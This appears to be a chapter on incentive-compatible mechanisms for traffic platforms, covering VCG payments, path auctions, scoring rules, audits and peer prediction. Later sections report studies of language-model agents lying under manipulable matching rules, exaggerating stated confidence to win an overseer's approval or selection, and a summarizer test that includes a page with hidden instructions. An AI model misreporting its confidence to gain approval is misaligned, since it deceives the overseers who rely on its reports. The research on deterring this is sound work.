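When payments are possible, the second-price rule extends to any choice that affects many agents. In *Mechanism Design*, Endriss (2008) traces the general form, called VCG after their initials, to Vickrey in 1961, Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973.

Suppose the platform must choose an outcome a, such as a complete assignment of drivers to routes. Agent i values outcome a at vᵢ(a) dollars but reports rᵢ(a), which may be false. The platform chooses the outcome a* with the highest total reported value.

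The first step is to give agent i the same goal as the platform. The platform does this by paying agent i the total value that all the other agents report for the chosen outcome. Agent i then ends up with

vᵢ(a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(a*)

Agent i's report can change this sum only by changing a*. The platform picks a* to maximize rᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(a). If agent i is honest, rᵢ equals vᵢ, so the platform maximizes what agent i receives. Lying therefore can't get agent i a better outcome.

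These payments would bankrupt the platform, which would pay every agent the whole of everyone else's benefit. But the platform can subtract any amount that does not depend on agent i's report without affecting the argument. Clarke's choice was the highest total that the others could have had if agent i had stayed away. Agent i then pays

pᵢ = maxᵦ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(a*)

where b ranges over all possible outcomes. This is the loss that agent i's presence causes the others. Nothing in the proof required the other reports to be true, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

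In the two-agent case, the shopper would have had a place worth $3 without the surgeon, so the surgeon pays $3. The surgeon loses nothing from the shopper's presence, so the shopper pays nothing. The payment also corrects the fault in selfish routing. At the planner's split, one more driver on A adds 12.5 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time, and one more on B adds 7.5 minutes. If each driver pays for that delay, the charge on A exceeds the charge on B by the value of five minutes. This cancels A's five-minute advantage, so drivers have no reason to leave the planner's split.

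### Buying a path through a network

The same payment can make the owners of links report their costs. Nisan and Ronen posed this problem in 1999, and *Mechanism Design* (Ozdaglar, Sharma and Broniatowski, 2005) sets it out. A separate agent owns each link of a network, and only that agent knows what it costs to carry a message over it. A buyer wants the cheapest path between two points. For each link, the network must have another path that avoids it, because the owner of an unavoidable link could demand any price.

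VCG pays each link on the cheapest path the highest cost it could have reported and still been chosen. Suppose the links on that path cost $2, $3 and $4, and the best alternative path costs $15. The first link could have reported up to $8, since 8 + 3 + 4 = 15, so VCG pays it $8.

| | True cost | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | $2 | $8 | $6 |
| Second link | $3 | $9 | $6 |
| Third link | $4 | $10 | $6 |
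| Whole path | $9 | $27 | $18 |

The buyer pays three times what the path costs, and far more than the alternative costs, because VCG pays the path's $6 saving over the alternative to each link separately. With k links, the total is c(P) + k(c(Q) − c(P)), where c(P) and c(Q) are the costs of the cheapest path and the alternative. Ten links that cost $1 each, with an alternative at $20, would receive $110 in total.

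Another truthful payment rule would not remove the problem. Elkind and colleagues prove that, for some costs, any truthful mechanism that covers the links' costs must pay at least c(P) + ½k(c(Q) − c(P)), where P and Q are separate paths of k links each and c is a path's total cost. Suppose both paths initially cost L, and the cost of one link on each then rises by a small amount e. There are k² possible pairs of raised links, and the mechanism must choose a winning path for each. Counting these outcomes shows that one path, say Q, has a link that, when raised, makes Q lose for at least half of the possible raised links on P. If P's links all return to their original costs while Q's link stays raised, P still wins, and at least half of its links could each have reported e more without losing. A truthful mechanism must pay each of those links at least e above its cost, so the total is at least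 L + ½ke.

This is a worst case, and a buyer who knows how costs are distributed can do better on average. For several natural distributions, Elkind and colleagues found that the truthful mechanism with the lowest expected payment pays at most a logarithmic factor more than the true cost, while VCG pays about √n times the cost. According to *True Costs of Cheap Labor Are Hard To Measure*, removing some links before the auction can also cut VCG's total payment by a factor of order n, but finding the best set to remove is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks. *First-Price Path Auctions* instead studies auctions that pay links what they ask, which removes the incentive to report true costs. In the equilibria it studies, where no group of links can gain much by changing its prices together, the buyer pays essentially no more than under VCG and often much less.

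In *Cost-effective Traffic Assignment for Multipath Routing in Selfish Networks*, Wu, Zhong and Liu apply a VCG-style payment to data traffic that a sender splits over several separate paths. Each node reports its spare bandwidth and how its forwarding cost rises with load, and honesty is again a dominant strategy. In their simulations, the total payment fell sharply as the number of paths rose from two to four, then more slowly. It grew with the number of nodes on each path, consistent with the formula above.

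### Collusion, false names and unbalanced budgets

The VCG proof covers only one agent lying at a time, so it gives no protection against agents that plan their lies together. If each link in the example reports $1 less than its true cost, the payments rise to $10, $11 and $12, and every link gains $2. On road A, the shopper's agent could report zero in return for a share of the $3 that this saves the surgeon. A minimum price fixed in advance would limit this saving without giving anyone a new reason to lie, but a place would stay empty if nobody valued it that highly. Collusion is also harder when many agents compete, because two drivers out of 1,000 could barely move the price.

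One owner can get the benefits of collusion by using several names. If a single link costs $9 and the alternative route costs $15, VCG pays the link's owner $15. If the owner registers it as three links in a row that cost $3 each, VCG pays $9 for each, or $27 in total. A platform that knows the physical network can refuse to treat one cable as three, but it can less easily tell whether two accounts belong to the same driver.

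The payments may also fail to balance. If delivery of the message is worth $20 to the buyer, the $9 path is worth using, but the buyer would have to pay $27 for it, so someone else must cover the loss or the message isn't sent. In the auction for road A, the platform has a surplus instead, and returning it can give agents a reason to misreport. If the platform gave the surgeon's payment to the shopper, the shopper's agent would report $9 instead of $3 to get a larger refund. The d'AGV mechanism, which Ozdaglar and colleagues discuss after VCG, balances the budget by charging for the average harm a report would cause, not the actual harm. Honesty is then an agent's best choice only if the others are honest too, and everyone has to know how likely each value is.

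*Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation* (Wang, Peeta and Wang, 2021) proposes payments between self-driving cars. The cars in a local area first work out how much traffic each route should carry. They then divide the routes among themselves according to preferences that each car reports, including the value its passengers place on time, and cars that gain from the assignment compensate those that accept a slower route. The scheme needs no outside money in the long run. Under stated conditions, a car benefits on average from taking part and reporting honestly, but it might still gain from a lie on a particular trip.

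Some drivers would refuse to pay, and they could reasonably object that willingness to pay measures wealth as well as urgency, so a rich shopper could outbid a poor patient on the way to hospital. A platform could instead give every driver the same number of credits, which they can spend only on faster routes. However, the VCG proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to an agent whatever happens, while the value of a credit depends on the trips its owner still expects to make.

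### Routes without payments

In a system without payments, an agent can gain even by lying about its destination. Serafino, Ventre and colleagues (2019), in *Social Cost Guarantees in Smart Route Guidance*, study a system that asks drivers where they are going and assigns routes to minimize the total distance. Roads have fixed capacities, and drivers may leave their assigned route if another has room.

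Their central example has two drivers who start at the same place, and a short road to a village, F, with room for only one of them. With the long road in the example set at 10 km, the distances are:

| | Via F | By the long road |
|---|---|---|
| First driver, to D | 11 km | 12 km |
| Second driver, to G | 11 km | 13 km |

The system minimizes the total distance by sending the second driver through F. But the first driver, who is going to D, could claim to be going to F. F is 1 km away by the short road and 21 km by the long one, so the system would give her the short road and send the second driver the long way. She would then continue through F to D, saving herself 1 km and adding 2 km to the second driver's trip.

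To remove the incentive for this lie, the system would have to send a driver who asks to go to F by the 21 km route. If she really were going there, the two drivers would travel 32 km in total, when the minimum is 14 km. As the long road gets longer, the ratio of the actual total to the minimum approaches 3. Giving the first driver the short road instead does not help, because the second driver could then tell the same lie. Serafino and colleagues conclude that no truthful rule without payments or random choices can guarantee a total below three times the minimum. The lie works because F is on the way to D. There is no such false destination on two parallel roads, and Maokai Lin reports in *Study of a New Mechanism for Traffic Coordination* that drivers on parallel networks have an incentive to send a central system their true routing information.

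Serial dictatorship is a simple truthful alternative. Drivers choose in a fixed order, and each gets the shortest route that still has room. Reporting a false destination cannot improve a driver's place in the order, and it may produce a route to the wrong place. But early drivers can block roads that later ones need much more. Even if the detours have plenty of room, the total distance can reach 2ⁿ − 1 times the minimum for n drivers, or 1,023 times for ten. Drawing the order at random reduces the limit to n times. In tests on a road map of Rome and two parts of New York's network, Serafino and colleagues found ratios far below these limits, and the fixed and random orders performed almost equally well.

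A lottery for the last place on road A would give nobody a reason to invent a hospital appointment, because the platform would not ask about urgency. But it would send the shopper ahead of the surgeon half the time. The place would be worth $6.50 on average to whoever received it, compared with $10 in the auction.

### Limiting the influence of each report

Many networks use a simpler payment than VCG, a price per unit that rises until demand matches capacity. *Network Utility Maximization based on Incentive Mechanism for Truthful Reporting of Local Information* (Gao, Zhao and Shen, 2019) shows that this price guarantees honesty from a user only if there is capacity to spare or the user cannot afford any of it. Suppose two users share 10 units of capacity, and each values an extra unit at 10 − x cents when it already has x. If both are honest, the price settles at 5 cents, and each buys 5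 units and gains 12.5 cents after paying for them. If one acts as though its value were 8 − x, the price settles at 4 cents, and that user gets only 4 units but gains 16 cents.

That user gains because it accounts for half of the demand. One car among thousands should have much less influence, but a large population does not guarantee this by itself, because a routing program may respond to one changed destination by switching to a quite different plan with different tolls.

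In *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2015) design a mediator, a program that cannot respond in this way. Drivers tell the mediator their starting point and destination, and it suggests a route to each of them. It also sets a toll for each road, which is the same for every driver. Drivers can lie to the mediator, ignore its suggestion or choose not to use it.

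The mediator limits the influence of each report through joint differential privacy. Suppose one driver changes her report. For any set of possible instructions to the other drivers, the probability that the mediator issues instructions from that set may rise by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small amount δ. Her own suggested route can change completely, as it must if she is to reach her destination. The mediator works in three steps:

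1. It computes a nearly optimal division of traffic, adding random noise during the calculation to hide the effect of any single report.
2. It adds more noise to the number of cars, y, on each road and sets the toll at (y − 1)(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y − 1)), where ℓ is the road's travel time. This is the delay that one car causes the others.
3. It finds the few drivers who could do much better on another route at these tolls, and changes their suggestions.

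If everyone follows the suggestions, nobody can save more than a small amount η₀ by changing route. A driver who lies could hope to do better by changing the tolls or the other drivers' routes, but she can barely affect their probabilities. If a trip can never cost more than C, counting time and tolls, she gains at most

η₀ + C(2ε + δ + β)

where β is the chance that the mediator's calculation fails. For instance, if C is 100 minutes, ε is 0.01, and δ and β are negligible, the second term is 2 minutes.

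A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the routes worse. With the trade-off Rogers and colleagues choose, the possible gain grows roughly as n^(4/5) for n drivers on a given network, in units where the longest delay on a road grows as n. As a share of that delay, the gain shrinks as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many drivers. The average travel time approaches the planner's optimum at the same rate, provided that travel time also grows nearly in proportion to n. The guarantee therefore becomes stronger as the number of drivers grows, but may be of little use in a small town. It is also weaker than a dominant strategy, because honesty is nearly the best choice only if the other drivers are honest and follow their suggested routes. A fleet that changed many reports at once could have much more influence than a single car.

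### Language models under truthful rules

These guarantees matter only if agents recognise that truthful reporting is in their interest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents ranked five partners, such as employers or schools, and a fixed rule turned the rankings into pairs. The researchers gave each agent the rule and everyone's true preferences, including its own, and let it submit any ranking. They ran 100 trials of every combination of rule, model, setting and preferences.

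Under random serial dictatorship, 99 to 100% of rankings were honest. Deferred acceptance also gives the agents that submit rankings no reason to misreport. Assignments stay provisional until all proposals are in, so an agent loses nothing by trying for its favourite first. On two sets of preferences from earlier experiments on people, the models were honest 95% of the time under this rule, compared with about 55% for the human subjects.

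The Boston rule fills places permanently, starting with first choices, so an agent that tries for a popular partner and fails may find its second choice already taken. The models often lied under this rule, and their lies usually got them the same partner or a better one. GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but was almost perfectly honest under serial dictatorship. This suggests that its behavior depends heavily on what the rules reward, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

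The models' behavior did not fully match theory. Agents cannot gain by lying under top trading cycles, in which they exchange priorities around a loop, but Gemini's honesty rate under this rule was mostly between 70 and 90%. Gemini was more honest under a modified form of deferred acceptance that sometimes rewards lies. GPT-5.2 was more honest under top trading cycles than under the modified rule, and it lied more when the task described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries. Under the modified rule, both models sometimes harmed themselves by lying, perhaps because they misunderstood it.

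Hoshino and colleagues also found that the models sometimes named a mechanism or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. The models may have recalled the right answer from textbooks instead of working it out. A new routing rule would have no such literature for agents to recall, so its designers would need to publish a clear explanation of why agents do best by reporting truthfully, and test whether agents act on it.

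### Why the scout can still lie

None of these rules makes the scout honest about the state of road A. The VCG proof compares an agent's honest report with its possible lies, holding the other agents' reports fixed. That is reasonable if each agent knows what an outcome is worth to it, an assumption Nisan calls the private-value model. But the surgeon's agent does not know what a place on A is worth until it learns from the scout whether the road is clear.

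Suppose the shopper's agent is the scout, and A is clear. If it reports this, the surgeon's agent bids $10 and wins, and the shopper gets nothing. If it reports an accident, the surgeon's agent bids zero. The shopper's agent can then claim to have a stop on A, bid $3 and get the place free. VCG is supposed to charge it for the harm it does to the surgeon, but the platform calculates that harm from the surgeon's bid, which the scout's lie has reduced from $10 to zero.

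The mediator of Rogers and colleagues does not solve this problem either, because it is designed for settings where everyone already knows how each road's travel time depends on traffic. The mediator can blur any one driver's destination because a good traffic plan hardly depends on it. Extending this limit on influence to the scout would defeat the purpose, since the scout's report is the only news of the accident, and if it cannot change the other drivers' routes, they will drive into the queue. A platform that wants to act on the report has to pay for the observation according to how well it matches what drivers later find on the road.

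## Truthful reporting of what an agent has seen

Anyone who drives along road A can see whether it is blocked, so a platform can pay the scout for a correct report or charge it for a wrong one. The payment or charge needed to keep the scout honest depends on how often the platform can find out what was true and how much the scout would gain by lying.

### Audits and fines

An audit checks reports, usually a random sample, against the facts. Suppose the platform checks each report with probability a, deciding only after the scout has posted it, and charges a fine F for each false one it finds. A believed lie saves the scout 15 minutes on either kind of day and brings an average fine of aF. The scout therefore has no reason to lie once aF is worth at least 15 minutes. If the platform checks one report in twenty, the fine must be worth at least 300 minutes, or five hours.

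The platform collects fines in money, so it also needs to know what the scout's time is worth. The shopper would pay $3 to save five minutes, which makes a 15-minute lie worth $9 and the necessary fine $180. The surgeon would pay $10 to save five minutes, so her scout would need a fine of $600. A platform that cannot tell the two apart has to set the higher fine for everyone. The burden on honest scouts is modest, since one whose camera is wrong on 2% of mornings would pay an average of 0.05 × 0.02 × $600, or 60 cents a day.

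Deterring a fleet takes a much larger fine. The 40 vans in the earlier example saved a total of 568 minutes by faking a jam on road A, so with a 5% chance of an audit, the fine would have to be worth about 189 hours to deter their owner. The platform might have to require a deposit to be sure of collecting the fine.

After a false report of an "accident", everyone else is on road B, so an audit means sending somebody to check road A or installing a camera there. Audits also don't stop a scout from staying silent. An honest scout averages 28 minutes and a silent one 22.6, so the platform has to pay the scout at least 5.4 minutes' worth a day to report regularly. The platform should agree on the payment in advance, because a scout that has just seen an accident would save 11 minutes by saying nothing. With 1,000 other drivers, who save a minute each on average, the payment is easily worthwhile.

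### A share of everyone's delay

A platform can deter lies without checking road A by charging the scout for the delay its report causes. It needs only the travel times it already records. Suppose the scout pays for a share s of the total travel time of N other drivers. A lie saves the scout 15 minutes but adds an average of 15 minutes to the other drivers' trips, which raises the scout's charge by the value of 15sN minutes. Lying stops being profitable once s exceeds 1/N. With 1,000 other drivers, a share slightly above one thousandth is enough.

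If the other drivers averaged 40 minutes, there may have been an accident or a false report of one. The platform does not need to know which. The scout does know, and knows that an honest report on a clear day would have brought the average down to 25 minutes. To avoid charging honest scouts for ordinary traffic, the platform can refund a fixed 28 minutes' worth a day. At a share of 1/N, an honest scout then receives a net 3 minutes' worth on a clear day, pays a net 12 after an accident, and breaks even over time.

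The right share of other drivers' losses to charge a scout depends on who owns it. When the 40 vans faked their jam, each saved 14.2 minutes and each of the other 960 drivers lost 14.2, so the platform would have to charge the fleet more than 40/960, or about 4%, of those drivers' total loss to make the lie unprofitable. If the company had registered its vans as 40 unrelated drivers and the platform charged only the van that reported one thousandth of the loss, the lie would still be very profitable.

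The charge also rewards good traffic, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty. They amount to the same thing if the scout can report only "clear" or "accident". But if it can state a probability and drivers believe it, a scout with a very large share would report a 12.5% chance of an accident on a clear day, because this would produce the planner's split. As before, the split would not last once drivers worked out that A was clear.

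### Paying for accurate probabilities

Scouts need to be able to state probabilities because they are not always sure. One that sees brake lights in the distance may think an accident 70% likely, and it would risk a fine whichever of the two words it chose. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the probability is the one the reporter believes. The Brier score is the standard example. If the scout reports a probability r, and y is 1 after an accident and 0 on a clear day, the score is

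1 − (r − y)²

A scout that believes the probability is q and reports r expects to lose q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² points, which equals q(1 − q) + (r − q)². Only (r − q)² depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. If the scout believes 70% and reports 90%, it loses on average 0.04 points more than if it had reported 70%.

This works if the reporter cares only about the score, but the scout also wants an empty road. Suppose each point of the score is worth η minutes to the scout, and drivers again take r at face value. On a clear day, a report of r reduces the share of drivers on A to 0.75 − r, until A empties at r = 0.75. This saves the scout 20r minutes, up to a maximum of 15, but lowers its score by r², which is equivalent to losing ηr² minutes. For any η above about 13, the scout's net gain is greatest at r = 10/η. The scout reports a 50% chance of an accident when η is 20 and a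 10% chance when η is 100. The report stays above zero however large η is, because the time saved is proportional to the exaggeration while the penalty is proportional to its square.

After an accident, a finite weight η is enough to remove the scout's incentive to misreport. Road A is empty whenever the reported probability r is above 75%, so a slight understatement gains the scout nothing. If the scout reports less than 75%, it saves 15 − 20r minutes but loses η(1 − r)². When η is 20, the gain never exceeds the loss, and the two are equal at r = 0.5, where both are 5 minutes.

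Scoring rules also assume that the reporter cares only about its average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for such a reporter may not be proper for one that dislikes risk. Under the Brier score, a risk-averse reporter shifts its report towards 50%, which earns 0.75 points whatever happens. A reporter whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its score would report about 78% when it believed 90%. This matters less for the owner of a large fleet, whose gains and losses average out over many reports.

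### Removing the reporter's stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, showed how to correct a scoring rule when the reporter has a stake in the decision that follows. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall, so she wants the mayor to expect rain.

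Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision her forecast leads to. Her private gain and the deduction cancel, which leaves her with only the proper score. He also proved that every payment rule that makes honesty her best choice has this form. The mayor does not have to announce in advance how he will decide, as long as he promises to deduct from her payment whatever she gains from his eventual decision.

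For the scout, the correction is a payment for travel time. If the platform pays the scout the value of each minute its trip should take, the scout no longer cares how full A is, and even a small η is enough to make its report exactly truthful. The platform should calculate the time from the traffic and the verified state of A, because a scout paid for the time it actually took could drive slowly to earn more.

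Boutilier also considers whether the forecaster would take part. A weak condition requires that an honest forecast never costs her money on average. A strong one requires that she does at least as well as if the mayor had chosen her favourite option, so she has no reason to stay silent in the hope that he will choose it. To meet the strong condition, the scout needs a payment worth 15 minutes a day, the time a believed lie would save it. However, if the scout knows that drivers will split as usual without its report, it needs only a payment worth the 5.4 minutes that silence would save it.

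The weak point is that the platform has to know the stake. Boutilier proves that if it knows each possible gain to within δ, the reporter can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Suppose the platform underestimates the value of the scout's time and covers only 90% of the stake. On a clear day, this leaves a stake of 2r minutes, and the scout reports 1/η instead of the 10/η it would report if none of the stake were covered. When η is 20, those reports are 5% and 50%.

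### Reports that decide who gets approval

Some platforms cannot use payments to offset the reporter's interest in the outcome. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an AI agent that reports the probability that its planned action will succeed. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, but a high enough report also gets it permission to act, which it values for its own sake. The overseer cannot change the scoring rule and chooses only how the probability of approval depends on the report.

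Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer's best rule gives agents a reason to misreport. If the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, agents exaggerate, but under the Brier score the overseer can correct this by subtracting the same constant from every report. But a linear rule cannot approve every action above the break-even probability and none below it. Any rule that does so leads some agents with different beliefs to send the same report, so no correction can recover what each of them believed.

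Their worked example shows that the overseer can still approve the right actions. Suppose it wants to approve those with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 points of Brier score to the agent. It should then approve only reports of 70% or higher. An agent with a 40% chance would lose (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09 points, by reporting 70%, which equals the value of approval. Agents with a lower chance would lose more than they gained, so they report honestly and get no approval. Agents between 40% and 70% all report 70%, and those above 70% report honestly. The overseer does not have to know how common each kind of agent is, but anyone else who reads "70%" as a probability will be misled.

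The method fails if approval is worth more than 0.36 points, because an agent with a 40% chance could then come out ahead by claiming certainty. The chance of approval can also rise gradually with reported confidence, instead of jumping at a sharp bar, if the rise is steep enough. In this example, it must somewhere rise by at least 6.7 percentage points for each extra point of reported confidence. Monitoring is a slow alternative. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a ten-point exaggeration takes on the order of a hundred outcomes.

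A threshold also helps keep the scout truthful. Suppose the platform publishes "accident" if r is at least 50% and "clear" otherwise, so that a slight exaggeration no longer moves any traffic. A scout that knows A is clear must now report at least 50% to save 15 minutes, which brings a penalty of at least η/4. If η is at least 60, the penalty is no smaller than the saving, so the scout reports zero. The same η is enough to keep it truthful after an accident.

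Unlike agents that all seek approval, scouts benefit from different messages on different days, and an unsure scout may still lie. If η is 100 and the scout thinks an accident is 80% likely, it can report just under the 50% warning threshold, lose 9 minutes' worth of score and save 15 minutes. A lower threshold would discourage this lie, but it would also reduce the score a scout would lose by triggering the warning after seeing a clear road.

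### Language models competing for selection

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scores and compensation on language-model agents. Each agent offers a contribution, such as a set of retrieved documents, and states its confidence that the contribution is relevant. The platform forwards the contributions with the highest stated confidence, and agents benefit from selection itself.

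A proper score alone cannot ensure that these reports are truthful. Suppose selection is worth b to an agent that can get over the cutoff by exaggerating its confidence by d. The Brier score penalty for this is ηd², so the agent gains by exaggerating whenever b is greater than ηd². For any η, this is true of an agent close enough to the cutoff.

Zhou and colleagues' audited pivot mechanism combines four payments:

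- It subtracts the value of being selected, as Boutilier's rule does.
- It charges the pivot payment from the VCG mechanism, the loss that the agent's presence causes the others, measured by their reported confidence.
- It pays for the value of a selected contribution that turns out to be relevant.
- It pays a Brier score for the stated confidence.

The platform needs to know the truth to calculate the last two payments, so it makes them only for contributions it audits. It chooses these at random after the agents have reported, from both selected and unselected contributions. To keep the average payment unchanged, it divides each payment by the probability of an audit. If that probability is 30%, for example, it multiplies the payment by about 3.3.

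Under these rules, reporting honestly is each agent's unique best choice, whatever the others report. The proof assumes that agents fix their contributions before stating their confidence, care only about their average income in the current round, and cannot influence the audits. It also assumes that the platform controls the benefit of selection and knows its exact value.

Compensation and a proper score would be enough for honesty under the same assumptions. The pivot payment and the credit for verified value increase an agent's loss if it changes the selection by mistake. In the experiments, an agent lost on average at least 0.65 points when its report changed the selection, compared with 0.34 under compensation and a score alone. The Brier score is still necessary because without it many reports earn the same number of points. In one case, an agent that believed the probability was 16.5%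 could have reported anything from 1% to 36% without losing points.

The main experiment used 200 web-search queries. Six agents, two built on each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places on each query. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payment rules. In some conditions, the agent could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report without marking the best one.

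| Payment rule | Payoff tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, asked again | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection is valuable | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection plus Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection plus Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated score | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot mechanism | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

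When selection depended on reported confidence, agents reported confidence 0.218 higher on average than when the researchers simply asked again. Scoring the reports with a plain Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but half of the agents below the cutoff still raised their reports above it.

The payoff tool made agents less honest under the plain score. The value of selection and η were both 1 in this experiment, so by the formula above every agent below the cutoff stood to gain by crossing it. More of them crossed it when they could see the payoffs. Agents that calculate better may therefore exploit a flawed rule more fully.

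The low figures for the two compensated rules call for some caution, because Zhou and colleagues tested language models under those rules only with the tool. The results show that models will choose honesty when a table shows that it brings the highest reward, but not that they would work this out for themselves. The simpler compensated score produced exactly the selection that honest reports would have produced on 92.5% of queries, against 85.5% for the pivot mechanism.

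In a second set of tests, a program chose the most profitable report for each agent, to show the effect of the rules without the models' mistakes. Six specialists diagnosed 50 database faults, and the platform forwarded two diagnoses for each fault. The success rate rose from 62.7% with a plain score to 90.7% with the pivot mechanism. Another rule, similar to the charge on realised delay, paid each agent for its actual contribution to the result. Its success rate was 82.7%, but the agents' stated probabilities were as far from their beliefs as under the plain score (about 0.34). This fits the earlier finding that a charge on results improves decisions without making reports exact.

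Better forecasting did not remove the incentive to misreport either. When agents first discussed their confidence with one another, their average Brier loss fell from 0.414 to 0.198. A program that maximized their payoffs under the plain score still moved the reports an average of 0.221 away from these improved beliefs.

Both compensated rules were sensitive to errors in the stake. With the exact value of selection, both reproduced the honest selection in 100% of cases. When the researchers misstated that value by 5%, the pivot mechanism did so in 46.5% of cases and the compensated score in about 15%. Sparse audits also made payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full auditing in the web-search task and 30 times as high in the database task, and the platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. With a 5% audit rate and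 η at 100, a scout that was certain and wrong could face a single charge worth 2,000 minutes, which a cautious owner might refuse to risk.

### Paying for agreement

Sometimes nobody can verify a report in time. For example, a stalled van may have gone before an inspector arrives, leaving only the reports of those who drove past. Peer prediction can be used in such cases because it pays a reporter according to how its report relates to other reports.

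Suppose road A has an accident 20% of the time, and two scouts each see its state correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The simplest scheme gives each scout one point if their reports match. If one scout sees an accident, the probability that the other has seen one too is (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01)/0.26, or 65%. If it sees a clear road, the probability that the other has too is 88%. Each scout therefore does best by being honest if it expects the other to be honest. If the scouts were right only 80% of the time, one that saw an accident would think the other equally likely to report an accident or a clear road, so it would gain nothing by being honest.

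Honesty is one of several equilibria. If both scouts always report the opposite of what they see, their reports match just as often. They do even better if they always report "clear" without looking. Multi-task schemes remove the reward for always reporting "clear" by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. A scout still earns a point if the two reports on the same morning match, but it loses a point if its report from a second morning matches the other scout's report from a third. Honest scouts' reports match 82% of the time on the same morning and 61.5% of the time across different mornings, so each scout earns an average of 0.205 points.

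| What both scouts do | Pay for matching | Pay for matching beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Report what they see | 0.82 | 0.205 |
| Report the opposite | 0.82 | 0.205 |
| Always report "clear" | 1 | 0 |
| Report "accident" on even dates only | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row illustrates an objection from *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). Reporters can coordinate using any cue they all see, but multi-task schemes assume they can coordinate only through the information the platform wants. Students grading one another's essays, for instance, could all judge by length. Such a cue varies between tasks, so the scheme treats agreement on it as genuine information.

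Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme cannot guarantee that honesty is the best equilibrium for the reporters if it relies only on their reports and works without advance knowledge of how likely each observation is. If looking properly takes effort, there are always situations in which honesty leaves every reporter worse off than following a cue. They also note that human participants reported truthfully in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

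One remedy is to combine peer prediction with random checks by a trusted observer. Gao and colleagues compared this combination with a simpler rule that pays according to the trusted observation when there is one and a fixed amount otherwise. They proved that the simpler rule needs no more checks than any suitable peer-prediction scheme they knew of. It also makes honesty a dominant strategy.

In the two-scout example, suppose that looking at the road takes effort worth 0.02 points to a scout. The platform checks a scout's report by comparing it with that of an inspector who is always right, using the same beyond-chance formula. When checked, an honest scout earns 0.256 points on average, and one that follows the calendar earns nothing. Under the simpler rule, checking about 8% of reports is enough to make looking worthwhile. If the platform instead uses peer prediction for unchecked reports,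 the scouts can earn 0.5 points each on unchecked mornings by following the calendar. Honesty is then better for them only if the platform checks at least about 57% of reports.

The comparison includes only the number of checks, not the amount the platform pays out. That suits Gao and colleagues' main example, in which teachers reward students with marks, but a platform that pays money would also have to count the fixed payments.

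### Peer prediction with language models

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses a multi-task scheme to decide which web pages an AI-written summary should rely on. The system breaks the pages into separate claims and records whether each page supports or contradicts each claim. It then scores each page by how much more its positions agree with those of other pages than chance would predict. Each page is judged only on claims drawn from other pages, so that sources can't choose the claims they are scored on. Pages that score above a threshold go into the summary, so sources are rewarded with visibility instead of money.

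The researchers tested the system on about 2,400 questions, using accurate pages, a deceptive page and a page with hidden instructions to the summarizing model. On the Natural Questions data set, the share of correct answers rose from 25.1% with an ordinary summary to 72.3% with the system. On ClashEval, it rose from 15.6% to 77.1%. Keeping only the claims that most pages supported gave about 38% correct answers on both data sets. When the researchers added four pages that contradicted every claim, the scheme scored those pages close to zero, just as it would score two scouts that always reported "clear".

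The researchers decided in advance which pages would be false, so these accuracy figures measure how well the system filters pages, not how authors would respond to it. They did test the incentive in a simulation, where an honest page's score fell steadily as they reversed more of its positions. But the guarantee for a threshold covers only pages where a substantial share of the claims are falsified. A scout that reported honestly on 19 roads and lied about A would lower its score by only a tenth under the same formula, from 0.205 to 0.184. That is still above the threshold of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used, so the scout would not be penalized for the lie.

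Some schemes do not even penalize a lone liar. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) bases rewards on the square of the determinant of a table that shows how often each pair of answers occurs. For the two honest scouts, the table contains 0.17 for two accident reports, 0.65 for two clear reports and 0.09 for each kind of disagreement. The determinant is 0.17 × 0.65 − 0.09², or about 0.10. If one scout reverses all its reports, the determinant only changes sign, so its square and the scout's reward stay the same.

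*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no peer-prediction scheme can rule out such consistent relabelling without some prior knowledge of how likely the answers are. A platform that knows accidents are rare would notice a scout that reported them on most mornings, but one that lied only occasionally would be harder to catch.

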